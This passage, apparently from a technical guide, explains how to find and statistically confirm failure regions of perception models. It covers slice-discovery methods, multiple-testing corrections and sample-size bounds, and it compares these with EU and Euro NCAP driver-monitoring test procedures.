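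Moss and colleagues applied their adaptive search to a network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera images. A flight simulator produced the images, and the search varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulations. To estimate the failure rate in operation, they used the surrogate to predict the outcome on a fine grid of settings and weighted each prediction by how common the setting is. The estimate was 0.58%. At that rate, sampling settings as they occur in operation would have produced only about six failures in 999 simulations, too few to map a failure region.

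Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so the 0.58% estimate can't be checked directly. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, which they chose rather than learned from flight records. They suggest flying a representative sample of the safe settings and comparing the detector's outputs with those from the simulator.

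A search that finds many failures can still measure their probability badly. Moss and colleagues showed this by switching off parts of their search on the problem with two square failure regions, with 90 tests per run:

| Rule for choosing tests | Tests that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain settings only | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted edge only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failure regions only | 71% | 22% |
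| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures kept selecting inputs where failures were already predicted. Testing only the predicted edge was even worse, because it can trace one region in detail and miss the other. A team that wants examples of failures for its developers can reasonably use the third rule. To estimate the size of the failure region, the team has to run a good share of its tests where it expects the system to work.

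## Finding unlisted failure regions in recorded data

A search over light, seat distance and lens transmittance can't reveal a failure that depends on something nobody thought to vary. But examples of that failure may already be among the errors a team has recorded. To find the failure region, the team has to notice what a group of errors has in common, then check whether the model fails more often under that condition.

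### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is a classic example from medicine. The team studied a classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then scored the classifier separately on cases with and without a drain.

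The score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

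The classifier had probably learned to look for the drain, much as other classifiers recognise a cow by the pasture, but faulty labels may also have contributed. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) checked labels from the same collection and found that about 90% of the pneumothorax labels were correct overall, but only 60% of those on X-rays without a drain. If the classifier scored the wrongly labelled X-rays like any others without a pneumothorax, their AUC would be 0.5, and the correctly labelled ones would need an AUC of 0.95 to produce the measured 0.77 (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). This is an extreme assumption, since X-rays with a wrong label probably resemble a pneumothorax more than most. Even so, a team should check the labels in a suspicious group before attributing the errors to the model.

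*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same pattern in a second collection, where the AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Drains can also explain other differences between groups. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a classifier performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the drains. Researchers still use the problem as a test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds its training sets so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

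### Slice discovery step by step

A slice is a subset of recorded data whose members share a property, such as "no chest drain". Slice discovery automates part of what the radiologist did. For the invented driver monitor, it would take five steps:

1. Run the eye-state classifier on labelled images that played no part in its training, and store its answers beside the correct ones.
2. Represent each image as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar vectors.
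3. Group images that have similar vectors and similar errors.
4. Describe what the images in each group share.
5. Collect new images that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated steps 2 to 4. For photographs, Domino takes its vectors from CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. It then fits a statistical model in which each group *j* has a typical vector, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of model outputs. An image with vector *z*, correct label *y* and model output *ŷ* fits group *j* in proportion to

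P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

γ sets how much the classifier's errors affect the grouping. At γ = 0, images are grouped only by appearance, so one group might contain all drivers with beards. At a very high γ, one group might contain every image of a closed eye that the classifier labeled open, however different the images look.

To describe a group, Domino averages the group's vectors and subtracts the average vector for the most common class in the group. CLIP can also turn phrases into vectors, so Domino searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose vector best matches the difference.

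Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. Each setting had at least one known slice on which the model did badly because examples were rare, a misleading cue was present, or labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it chose to describe a slice was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. Since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known slices, finding none is weak evidence that no failure region exists. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could create a false sense of security.

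The main weakness is that the method can't find a group defined by a property the vectors don't capture. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, and few captions mention how much near-infrared light a lens transmits, so its vectors may miss that property. A team could use the classifier's own internal numbers instead. In Domino's tests on photographs, these generally worked worse than CLIP's vectors, but they worked nearly as well when the model relied on a misleading cue, because a model has to represent a cue to use it. The X-ray classifier fits this pattern. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped its pneumothorax cases by its internal numbers, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. However, the same method didn't separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

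### Tagging every image first

In *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), a language model that can read images first proposes attributes, such as object colour, background clutter and sharpness. It then tags every image with a value for each attribute, and a program calculates the perception model's accuracy for every combination of tags.

Fifty yes-or-no attributes give 156,800 combinations of three attribute values. HiBug2 skips any combination that matches fewer than ten images, along with every combination that adds more values to it, since those can't match more images. With four attributes per combination, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

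The method can find conditions that an expert would be unlikely to list. For example, an image classifier called BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence. But the output can be very long. HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for one classifier of bear photographs and 11,357 for a model that estimates people's poses.

These thousands of slices overlap, so they are not all separate failures. When Chen and colleagues retrained a classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy rose from 50% to 88% on that slice and improved slightly on overlapping slices.

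Some of the slices are probably due to chance. HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if its accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure, and a slice can contain as few as ten images. As a hypothetical example, if overall accuracy is 80% and a ten-image slice is no harder than the rest, the classifier still has a 3.3% chance of getting five or fewer images right. Among 10,000 such slices, about 330 would count as error slices.

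Small slices are also sensitive to wrong tags. Two wrongly tagged images can shift the accuracy of a ten-image slice by 20 points, which is the whole gap the rule is meant to detect. Chen and colleagues argue that a few tagging errors hardly change a slice's average, but this is true only for large slices.

### Errors on single objects

A detector may miss one of a dozen cars in a street image. An analysis that marks the whole image as an error doesn't record which car the detector missed. Tags also can't easily express relations between objects. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify that a person is standing in front of the bicycle.

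*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore works with single objects and whole phrases. A language model generates phrases describing conditions that could cause errors, drawing on both general knowledge and captions of the dataset. A second model scores how well each phrase fits each object, from 0 to 1. The software keeps a phrase only if errors become more common as its score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend.

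The researchers also built a benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 public images. Three experts defined 21 slices for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to another 21 slices for segmentation. The main score is precision at 10. For each known slice, this is the share of the ten best-fitting members of a method's best-matching group that belong to the slice. On detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63.

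GH-ESD also produced a shorter list, with 102 slices against 3,666. A language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known slice, compared with 36% for HiBug2. That model had also helped write GH-ESD's phrases, so it may have favoured them. The benchmark is also easier than real data, because its makers replaced all errors outside the known slices with correct answers.

One weakness of GH-ESD is that a single missed object can be enough for it to keep a phrase. It calculates the slope of the error rate within many small windows of the fit score and keeps the phrase if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In an invented example, if five objects have fit scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 2, ten times the limit. Using the steepest slope from many windows makes such chance results more likely.

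### Grouping errors by the model's own concepts

In all these methods, a separate model describes the errors, and its description may have nothing to do with why the model under test failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concepts that people can understand, then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. For the invented monitor, the concepts might be "upper lid visible", "iris visible" and "bright dot on the eye".

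An engineer can change one estimated concept by hand and see whether the answer changes. CB-SLICE uses such changes to select the concepts that most affect the model's answers. It then groups the model's errors by the estimated values of those concepts and names the concepts that best account for each group. In a test where the model added two handwritten digits, one group contained sums the model got wrong because it read a 3 on the right as a 2.

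Sometimes every named concept is correct but the answer is still wrong. This usually means the combination of concepts was rare in training, so training on more examples of it may help.

Konforti and colleagues compared precision at 10 on four benchmarks. The figures below are for concept bottleneck models whose two stages trained together:

| Benchmark | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
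| Birds on unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors (MetaShift) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits (MNIST-Sum) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. Domino scores 0.62 on Waterbirds here but 1.00 in the GH-ESD paper. The two papers used different models, and Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set so that the images wouldn't reveal the known slices.

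CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and a complete set of concept labels. It can't name a condition, such as lens transmittance, that nobody thought to include as a concept, which is a serious drawback when looking for unlisted conditions. CB-SLICE also groups only the errors, so it can't show how often the model fails on similar images. In the Waterbirds test, the models still classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, although these birds form one of the benchmark's known error slices.

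### How chance produces apparent failure regions

Suppose a team tests 200 harmless slices of the invented monitor's recordings and eight that are real failure regions (invented figures). For each slice, a statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as many errors as observed if the slice is no worse than the rest. The team flags every slice with a p-value below 5%, so on average it flags 10 of the 200 harmless slices by mistake. If the test also detects all eight failure regions, 10 of the 18 flagged slices are false alarms.

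The false failure regions can look convincing because the team selected them for their high error rates. To correct for this selection, the team writes down the 18 descriptions and then tests them on a confirmation set of recordings it did not use in the search. These recordings should come from other drivers, since a new video of the same person can repeat errors caused by that person's particular face and glasses.

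Each of the ten harmless slices now has a 5% chance of passing again, so an average of 0.5 will remain. The probability that at least one passes is still about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the team should also correct for the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.28% for 18 slices. The chance of accepting even one harmless slice is then at most 5%, but such a strict limit can miss real failure regions that contain few examples. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the *k*th with k × 5%/18, and accepts every slice up to the last one that meets its limit. Under its usual assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted slices are harmless on average.

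These are the seven lowest p-values in an invented confirmation test. The other 11 are above 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.40% | 0.83% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 0.80% | 1.11% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 1.30% | 1.39% | 0.28% |
| 6 | 3.00% | 1.67% | 0.28% |
| 7 | 4.10% | 1.94% | 0.28% |

Without a correction, the team would accept seven slices. It accepts five with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni.

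A team could skip the confirmation set and correct the original search results for multiple comparisons instead, but it would have to count every slice the search considered, including those it discarded. A search over tags can consider hundreds of thousands of slices, and with a clustering method such as Domino, it isn't clear what to count.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of GH-ESD that replaces the steepest slope with a significance test. It had about the same F1 score as the original (0.78 against 0.77) and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. That makes it the safer choice, though it still needs confirmation on new data.

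The confirmation set also has to contain enough examples of the condition. If a slice makes up 0.5% of drowsiness events, 2,000 new events will include only about ten examples. Staging the condition with volunteers is often cheaper than recording more events. Confirming a slice shows only that the model performs worse on it than on average. To decide whether the slice's error rate exceeds the limit, the team needs confidence bounds on that rate.

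### When a fluent description is wrong

Domino always returns the phrase on its list that fits best, even if none fits well. Konforti and colleagues found that, for a group of misclassified women's faces, Domino gave the explanation "man" and another tool, Bias-to-Text, gave "native". Mistakes this obvious do little harm, but a plausible but wrong description is more dangerous because people are less likely to check it.

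A description can also fit a group of images well without identifying a failure region. Suppose a tool returns 20 errors of the invented monitor, and 18 of the drivers have beards. "Fails on bearded drivers" fits the group, but the monitor may work normally on 1,000 other bearded drivers in the recordings, and the 18 may all have worn infrared-blocking glasses. Slice discovery looks for errors, so it tends to return an unrepresentative sample of bearded drivers.

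In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw wrong conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detection model did badly. Some groups came from Domino or a similar tool, PlaneSpot, and others were errors chosen at random. For each group, the students described where they thought the model failed. The researchers then searched for photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

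| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fit their group well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

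The study tested only whether people could describe a failure, but a team that tried to fix the failures by collecting new training data for every PlaneSpot description would have wasted about half its effort. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but that the model gets right. In the invented case, a few dozen correctly handled images of bearded drivers without glasses would quickly refute the beard theory. Disagreement can be useful too, because the team can test each person's description separately.

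### Where the recorded errors come from

Slice discovery can find only errors that someone has recorded and labelled. Many cars save a short video when a system raises an alert. These videos are a good source of false alerts, but they can't contain a miss, because a miss is an event without an alert.

Of the invented monitor's 10,000 drowsiness events, 200 happen behind blocking sunglasses, and the monitor misses 80 of those. A log triggered by its alerts contains only the other 120, so sunglasses appear in 1.2% of the log's drowsiness events instead of 2%, and the monitor seems to work perfectly behind them. Because the log contains none of the misses, no analysis of it can find this failure region, however large the log becomes.

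Recording at random times avoids the bias but takes a very long time. If drivers have one drowsiness event per 100 hours (an invented figure), random recordings contain one event that the monitor misses behind blocking sunglasses for every 12,500 hours of video. People also have to label the recordings, since the monitor's own output can't be used as the correct answer.

Near misses are a more efficient trigger for saving video. The car could record whenever it drifts out of its lane or brakes by itself, whatever the monitor reports. If drivers drifted out of the lane in 20% of the events that the monitor misses and in 5% of those with a warning (invented figures), lane drift would trigger recording four times as often in missed events as in those with a warning.

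| 10,000 events (all numbers invented) | Missed, with lane drift | Warned, with lane drift | Apparent miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sunglasses | 16 | 6 | 73% | 40% |
| Everything else | About 20 | About 485 | 4% | 1% |

Blocking sunglasses account for almost half of the lane drifts without a warning, so an engineer who watches those 36 videos will probably notice the sunglasses. But miss rates calculated from lane drifts are much too high, because a warned driver is less likely to drift. Near misses can therefore help engineers find a failure region, but they can't be used to estimate its miss rate.

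Driver complaints are much better at revealing false alerts than misses. A driver who gets a false alert every morning in low sun will complain about it, but one who nods off for three seconds without a warning may never know. Complaints may still contain a detail that nobody listed, such as a particular pair of glasses or a device on the dashboard.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal missed detections even when no near miss occurs. If the steering suggests a drowsy driver but the camera reports open eyes, the car can save the video for review. It can do the same when lidar detects an object on the road and the camera doesn't. Later images can also reveal earlier misses, because a stationary car first detected at 20 metres was already there when it was 60 metres away.

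Disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so somebody has to check. It also can't be used to find conditions in which both sensors fail together, as two cameras of the same type would if sunglasses blocked their view of the eyes.

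## Deciding from test results whether a condition is acceptable

Suppose volunteers wearing lightly tinted lenses close their eyes for three seconds, 20 times in total, and the hypothetical monitor warns every time, giving a measured miss rate of zero. A monitor that misses one event in ten would also pass 20 independent tests 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so this result is only weak evidence against a miss rate of 10%. The number of tests a team needs depends on the limit it has set for the miss rate and the risk of wrong approval it accepts.

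### How many clean tests support a claim

Let α be the limit on the miss rate in one condition, and δ the accepted risk of approving a monitor that exceeds it. If the true miss rate equals α, the probability of *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − α)ⁿ. A higher miss rate makes it smaller still. The team therefore needs enough tests that

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

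n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

This is the zero-failure bound. For δ = 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, it gives these numbers:

| Claim about the miss rate | Clean independent tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the limit α on the miss rate is small, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below α takes about 3/α tests with no misses. Halving the limit therefore roughly doubles the number of tests, while raising the confidence to 99% increases it by only about half. For a 5% limit, the number rises from 59 to 90.

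"95% confidence" means that a monitor that fails to meet the limit would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a monitor that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. One with a true miss rate of 1%, well inside a 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 tests without a miss. The team can allow a few misses if it runs more tests:

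| Misses allowed | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a monitor with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 59 tests but would add 34 more after a single miss to reach the second row, a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 5% gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of approval rises to 7.5%.

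Showing that a condition is unacceptable can take far fewer tests than showing that it is acceptable. If the true miss rate behind blocking sunglasses were 5%, three or more misses in ten closures would occur only 1.2% of the time. Three misses in ten closures are therefore good evidence of a failure region, but ten closures without a miss are weak evidence that there is none.

### When 43 tests count as 16

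Euro NCAP's dossier guidance, the source of the 432 combinations, suggests 43 test cases for each occlusion level, such as 43 with a face mask and 43 in light above 20,000 lux. Solving the zero-failure bound for α shows what 43 clean results are worth:

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 6.7%

One miss among the 43 would raise the bound to 10.6%. The guidance defines these counts for distraction but not for drowsiness, microsleep or sleep, so a team testing eye closure has to use the distraction counts or choose its own.

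The 6.7% figure is calculated as if the 43 tests were independent. The numbers of people the guidance suggests for each stature add up to ten, so each person would supply about four of the cases. Those four would share a face, a seating position and perhaps glasses. If the monitor misses one, it is more likely to miss the others.

Let *m* be the number of tests per person and ρ the correlation between two tests of the same person. The variance of the overall miss rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent tests, so the *n* tests carry about as much information as

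n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 43, m = 4.3 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, that is 43/2.65, or about 16, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 6.7% to about 17%. Putting this number into the zero-failure bound is an approximation, but the extremes make sense. At ρ = 0 the tests count in full. At ρ = 1 every person gives the same result each time, so the 43 tests count as ten and the bound is 26%.

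Filming the same ten people more often helps very little. At ρ = 0.5, they can never count as more than 20 independent tests (10/0.5), so the upper bound on the miss rate can't fall below 14%. To show a miss rate below 5%, the team could test 59 people once each, or 37 people four times each, which takes fewer volunteers but 148 tests.

The team can't estimate the correlation ρ from a series with no misses, because 43 identical results show no differences between people. They could estimate it from conditions in which the monitor does miss events, though ρ may differ between conditions. The cautious choice is to count the number of people tested rather than the number of results.

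The number of independent units matters most for small groups. The same guidance suggests testing one person in each of three ranges of lid opening, including 6 to 8 millimetres. Even if the person in that range closes her eyes a hundred times, she is only one independent unit of evidence about other people with narrow eyes. With one unit and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

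### Moving a lidar detector from clear weather into rain

Road recordings have a similar problem because consecutive frames show the same cars. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) measured how much this repetition changes conclusions about whether a lidar detector that meets a performance target in one condition still meets it in another.

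The detector combines four networks of the same design and reports a car if at least three of them detect it. Two indicators measure the uncertainty of each detection. The spatial indicator rises when the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and the existence indicator rises when their confidence falls. The software rejects any detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold.

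The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. A detection is wrong if the object isn't there or the detector places it badly. The target doesn't cover missed cars.

The applicability test has three steps:

1. Select a threshold on recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, using a method that keeps the wrong share within the limit there with 95% confidence.
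2. Use the same threshold on recordings from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the wrong share in that second condition.

The target is applicable in the second condition if the whole interval lies at or below the limit, and not applicable if the whole interval lies above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the outcome is "not determined", and Patel and Jung recommend recording more data and treating the condition as unverified. Without this third outcome, a team could easily conclude that the detector is fine because they found no violation.

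Patel and Jung applied the test to two public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes. They transferred thresholds between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and, as a control, between the two collections, each with its own detector. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the recordings to see whether the outcomes depended on the division.

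Treating each frame as independent gave 168 outcomes out of 240 that were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 10% limit, moving a threshold to far distance or rain gave "not applicable" in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Moving it the other way always gave "applicable". At the 1% limit, some changes of distance gave "not applicable" in some divisions, but no change of weather did.

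Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a move rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A frame without accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a detector that rejects everything meets any limit. Patel and Jung therefore report every "applicable" outcome together with the share of correct detections that pass the threshold, and they call for a second target on missed objects.

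### Why frames and sequences gave different answers

When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence, rather than each frame, as one unit, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were determined. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit, so no transfer was still rated "not applicable".

A nuScenes sequence lasts about 20 seconds, and its labelled frames are half a second apart. Forty frames of the same cars from nearly the same position are closer to one observation than to 40. The part of nuScenes used for the study has 968 daylight rain frames, but they come from only 24 sequences, and each test used 9 to 12 of these. The applicability test splits its 5% error probability evenly between the two possible wrong verdicts, so a claim that the target is met has an error probability of 2.5%. With that error probability, even 12 sequences without a single wrong detection would give an upper bound of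 26% on the failure rate.

For the 1% limit, the zero-failure bound requires 299 independent sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, and KITTI's has 45.

Dividing the frames randomly could have caused part of the difference, because it puts nearly identical frames in both the selection and test data. Patel and Jung checked this by keeping each sequence whole when dividing the data, while still counting frames. Every transfer that had been "not applicable" in at least four of the five divisions was "not applicable" again, which points to counting frames as the main cause.

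Sequences are a better unit than frames for a safety argument, but counting them may still overstate the independent evidence, since several nuScenes sequences can come from one drive, with the same car, day and weather. The frame results are still a useful warning that suggests the target fails in rain at the 10% limit, which is a good reason to record many more rainy drives before relying on the detector in rain.

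### Why AUROC did not reveal the change in rain

Developers often summarise an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC, the same score that the pneumothorax study used. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Patel and Jung compared it with the share of wrong detections before the threshold removes any:

| Change of condition | AUROC | Share of wrong detections |
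|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI (spatial indicator) | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes (spatial indicator) | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes (existence indicator) | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |

At long distances, the indicator became worse at separating wrong detections from correct ones, and its AUROC fell. In rain, it separated them about as well as before, but there were more wrong detections.

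Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in both clear weather and rain (both rates are invented). In clear weather, 33 of 100 detections are wrong, so the software accepts 6.6 wrong detections and 53.6 correct ones, which makes 11% of the accepted detections wrong. In rain, 42 of 100 are wrong, and the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises to 15%. AUROC can't reflect this increase because it compares one wrong detection with one correct detection, regardless of how common each kind is.

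How the errors were spread over frames added to the effect. With all accepted detections pooled, the measured share that were wrong rose from 12% in clear weather to 17% in rain. When this share was calculated for each frame and then averaged, it rose from 9% to 17%. A single wrong detection makes a frame's share 10% if the frame has ten accepted detections, but 100% if it is the only one. AUROC also does not account for how errors are spread over frames.

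The rainy sequences differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study doesn't show that rain itself caused the change. It also used one type of detector, and the nuScenes version found only 40% of the labelled cars. The explanation of why AUROC stayed high doesn't depend on these details. For example, if drivers are drowsy less often by day than at night, and a drowsiness monitor has the same AUROC at both times, a larger share of its warnings will be false by day.

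Patel and Jung also point out that a safety argument relying on several outcomes has to divide δ by their number. The occlusion factors in Euro NCAP's guidance have 17 levels. If the true miss rate were exactly 5% at every level, and each level had 59 independent tests, the chance that at least one level would pass by luck is about 57%. Dividing δ by 17 keeps that chance below 5% and raises the number of tests required without a miss at each level from 59 to 114. This is the Bonferroni correction, used here to limit false passes instead of false discoveries.

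### What the official tests involve

Official tests are much smaller than these numbers require. In the table below, the EU type-approval test covers distraction warnings, and the Euro NCAP column describes spot checks under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

| | EU type approval | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Driver states | Distraction | Mainly distraction, microsleep, sleep and unresponsiveness |
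| Test driver | At least one | Must fit the protocol's ranges |
| Accessories | By default no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair | One at random in each warning or intervention test: cap, brimless hat, dark sunglasses or mask |
| Weather | Set-up minimises the effect of sun, wind and rain | No rain, and no driving towards or away from direct sun |
| Other evidence | Manufacturer's file | Manufacturer's dossier |

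In the EU test, the driver stares at a point such as the glove box, the gear lever or her own lap until a warning sounds or the deadline for it has clearly passed. The European Commission lists 14 zones and requires each point to be tested in two speed ranges, so testing one point per zone takes 28 measurements.

If the system misses a glance, the tester repeats the measurement up to twice, and the point counts as a failure only if the system misses all three times. The repeats are meant to filter out human mistakes, such as a driver glancing back at the road too early, but they also make it easier for an unreliable system to pass. A system that misses 20% of glances at random would miss three in a row at a given point 0.8% of the time, and would have an 80% chance of passing all 28 measurements.

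The manufacturer must document what the test does not cover, including the system's limitations and repeated tests with human drivers, and must report the number of participants and their demographics. The rules require participants to be representative of the driving population but set neither a minimum number of participants nor a maximum miss rate. An approval authority could therefore receive a thorough study of 200 drivers from one manufacturer and a much less thorough one from another.

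UN Regulation No. 183 may soon extend this approach beyond the EU. Countries in the World Forum adopted it in March 2026 by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new regulations from that session are expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026), dated 25 June.

Euro NCAP's random accessory makes its spot checks harder than the EU test, but its weather rules exclude direct sun, one of the hardest conditions for a cabin camera. Rain matters less inside the car, and some of the checks involve automatic braking, where tests have to be repeatable. The protocol still requires monitors to work in up to 100,000 lux, but the manufacturer has to supply the evidence for bright sun from ahead.

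The assessment of drowsiness detection relies even more on the dossier. In the test procedure, the driver closes her eyes for up to four seconds to simulate a microsleep and up to seven seconds to simulate sleep. The procedure includes no such check for drowsiness, though Euro NCAP reserves the right to investigate a manufacturer's claim.

### Euro NCAP's guidance rates

The dossier guidance also suggests detection rates and false alert rates. The last column of the table below adds the number of hours without a false alert needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false alert rate is no higher than suggested. If false alerts occur independently at a rate λ per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/λ.

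| Driver state | Detection rate | False alerts per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 80%, or 60% for eye-only glances at mirrors and instruments | 0.05 | 60 |
| Short distraction, phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5, shared with other impairment | 6 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 300 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 600 |

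Euro NCAP describes the values as "indicative only and NOT a pass criteria". Version 1.1 of the guidance dates from October 2025, but Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving* page still lists it beside the July 2026 versions of the protocol and test procedure, so the values appear to be current.

The guidance suggests 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same at night, or 60 to 200 hours in total. If no false alert occurs, that is just enough to support the false alert rate for distraction, but not the rates for microsleep, sleep or unresponsiveness. For sleep, 200 hours without a false alert would show only that the rate is below 0.015 per hour, which is three times the suggested value.

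The detection rates are averages over people. A monitor reaches 80% if it detects every long distraction in eight people and none in two others, or if it detects four out of five in everyone. In the first case, the two people probably belong to a group for whom the monitor doesn't work, and a dossier that reports only the average would not show this.

### What spot checks are good for

Euro NCAP uses spot checks to verify selected claims in the dossier, so it would be unfair to judge them as estimates of the miss rate. A single clean test of sleep detection gives an upper bound of 95% on that rate, which is nearly useless.

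They can do this well because the manufacturer doesn't choose the sample. Euro NCAP picks at least half of the claimed gaze locations for each type of movement at random and tells the laboratory before testing begins. The selection excludes driving-related glances, such as mirror checks. Suppose a manufacturer claims ten locations and the monitor never works at two of them. A random selection of five has a 78% chance of including at least one of those two, so a manufacturer that exaggerates its claims takes a considerable risk. The test also costs far less than repeating the whole dossier.

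The laboratory also tests a finished car, where it can catch a misplaced camera or a late software change that the manufacturer's earlier recordings could not reveal. During a separate drive on public roads, the test driver notes irrelevant alerts, such as a drowsiness warning when she feels wide awake. Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points if it finds serious problems with driver acceptance.

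Spot checks are much weaker against failures that occur only in some conditions and only some of the time. The invented monitor misses 40% of events behind blocking sunglasses. If the laboratory runs one sleep test and each of the four accessories is equally likely, the driver has a 25% chance of wearing those sunglasses. The test therefore has only a 10% chance (25% × 40%) of exposing the failure region.

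Euro NCAP makes an exception for monitors that inform the driver within ten seconds. Even if the test exposed the invented monitor, the exception wouldn't apply, because the monitor registers no failure to report.

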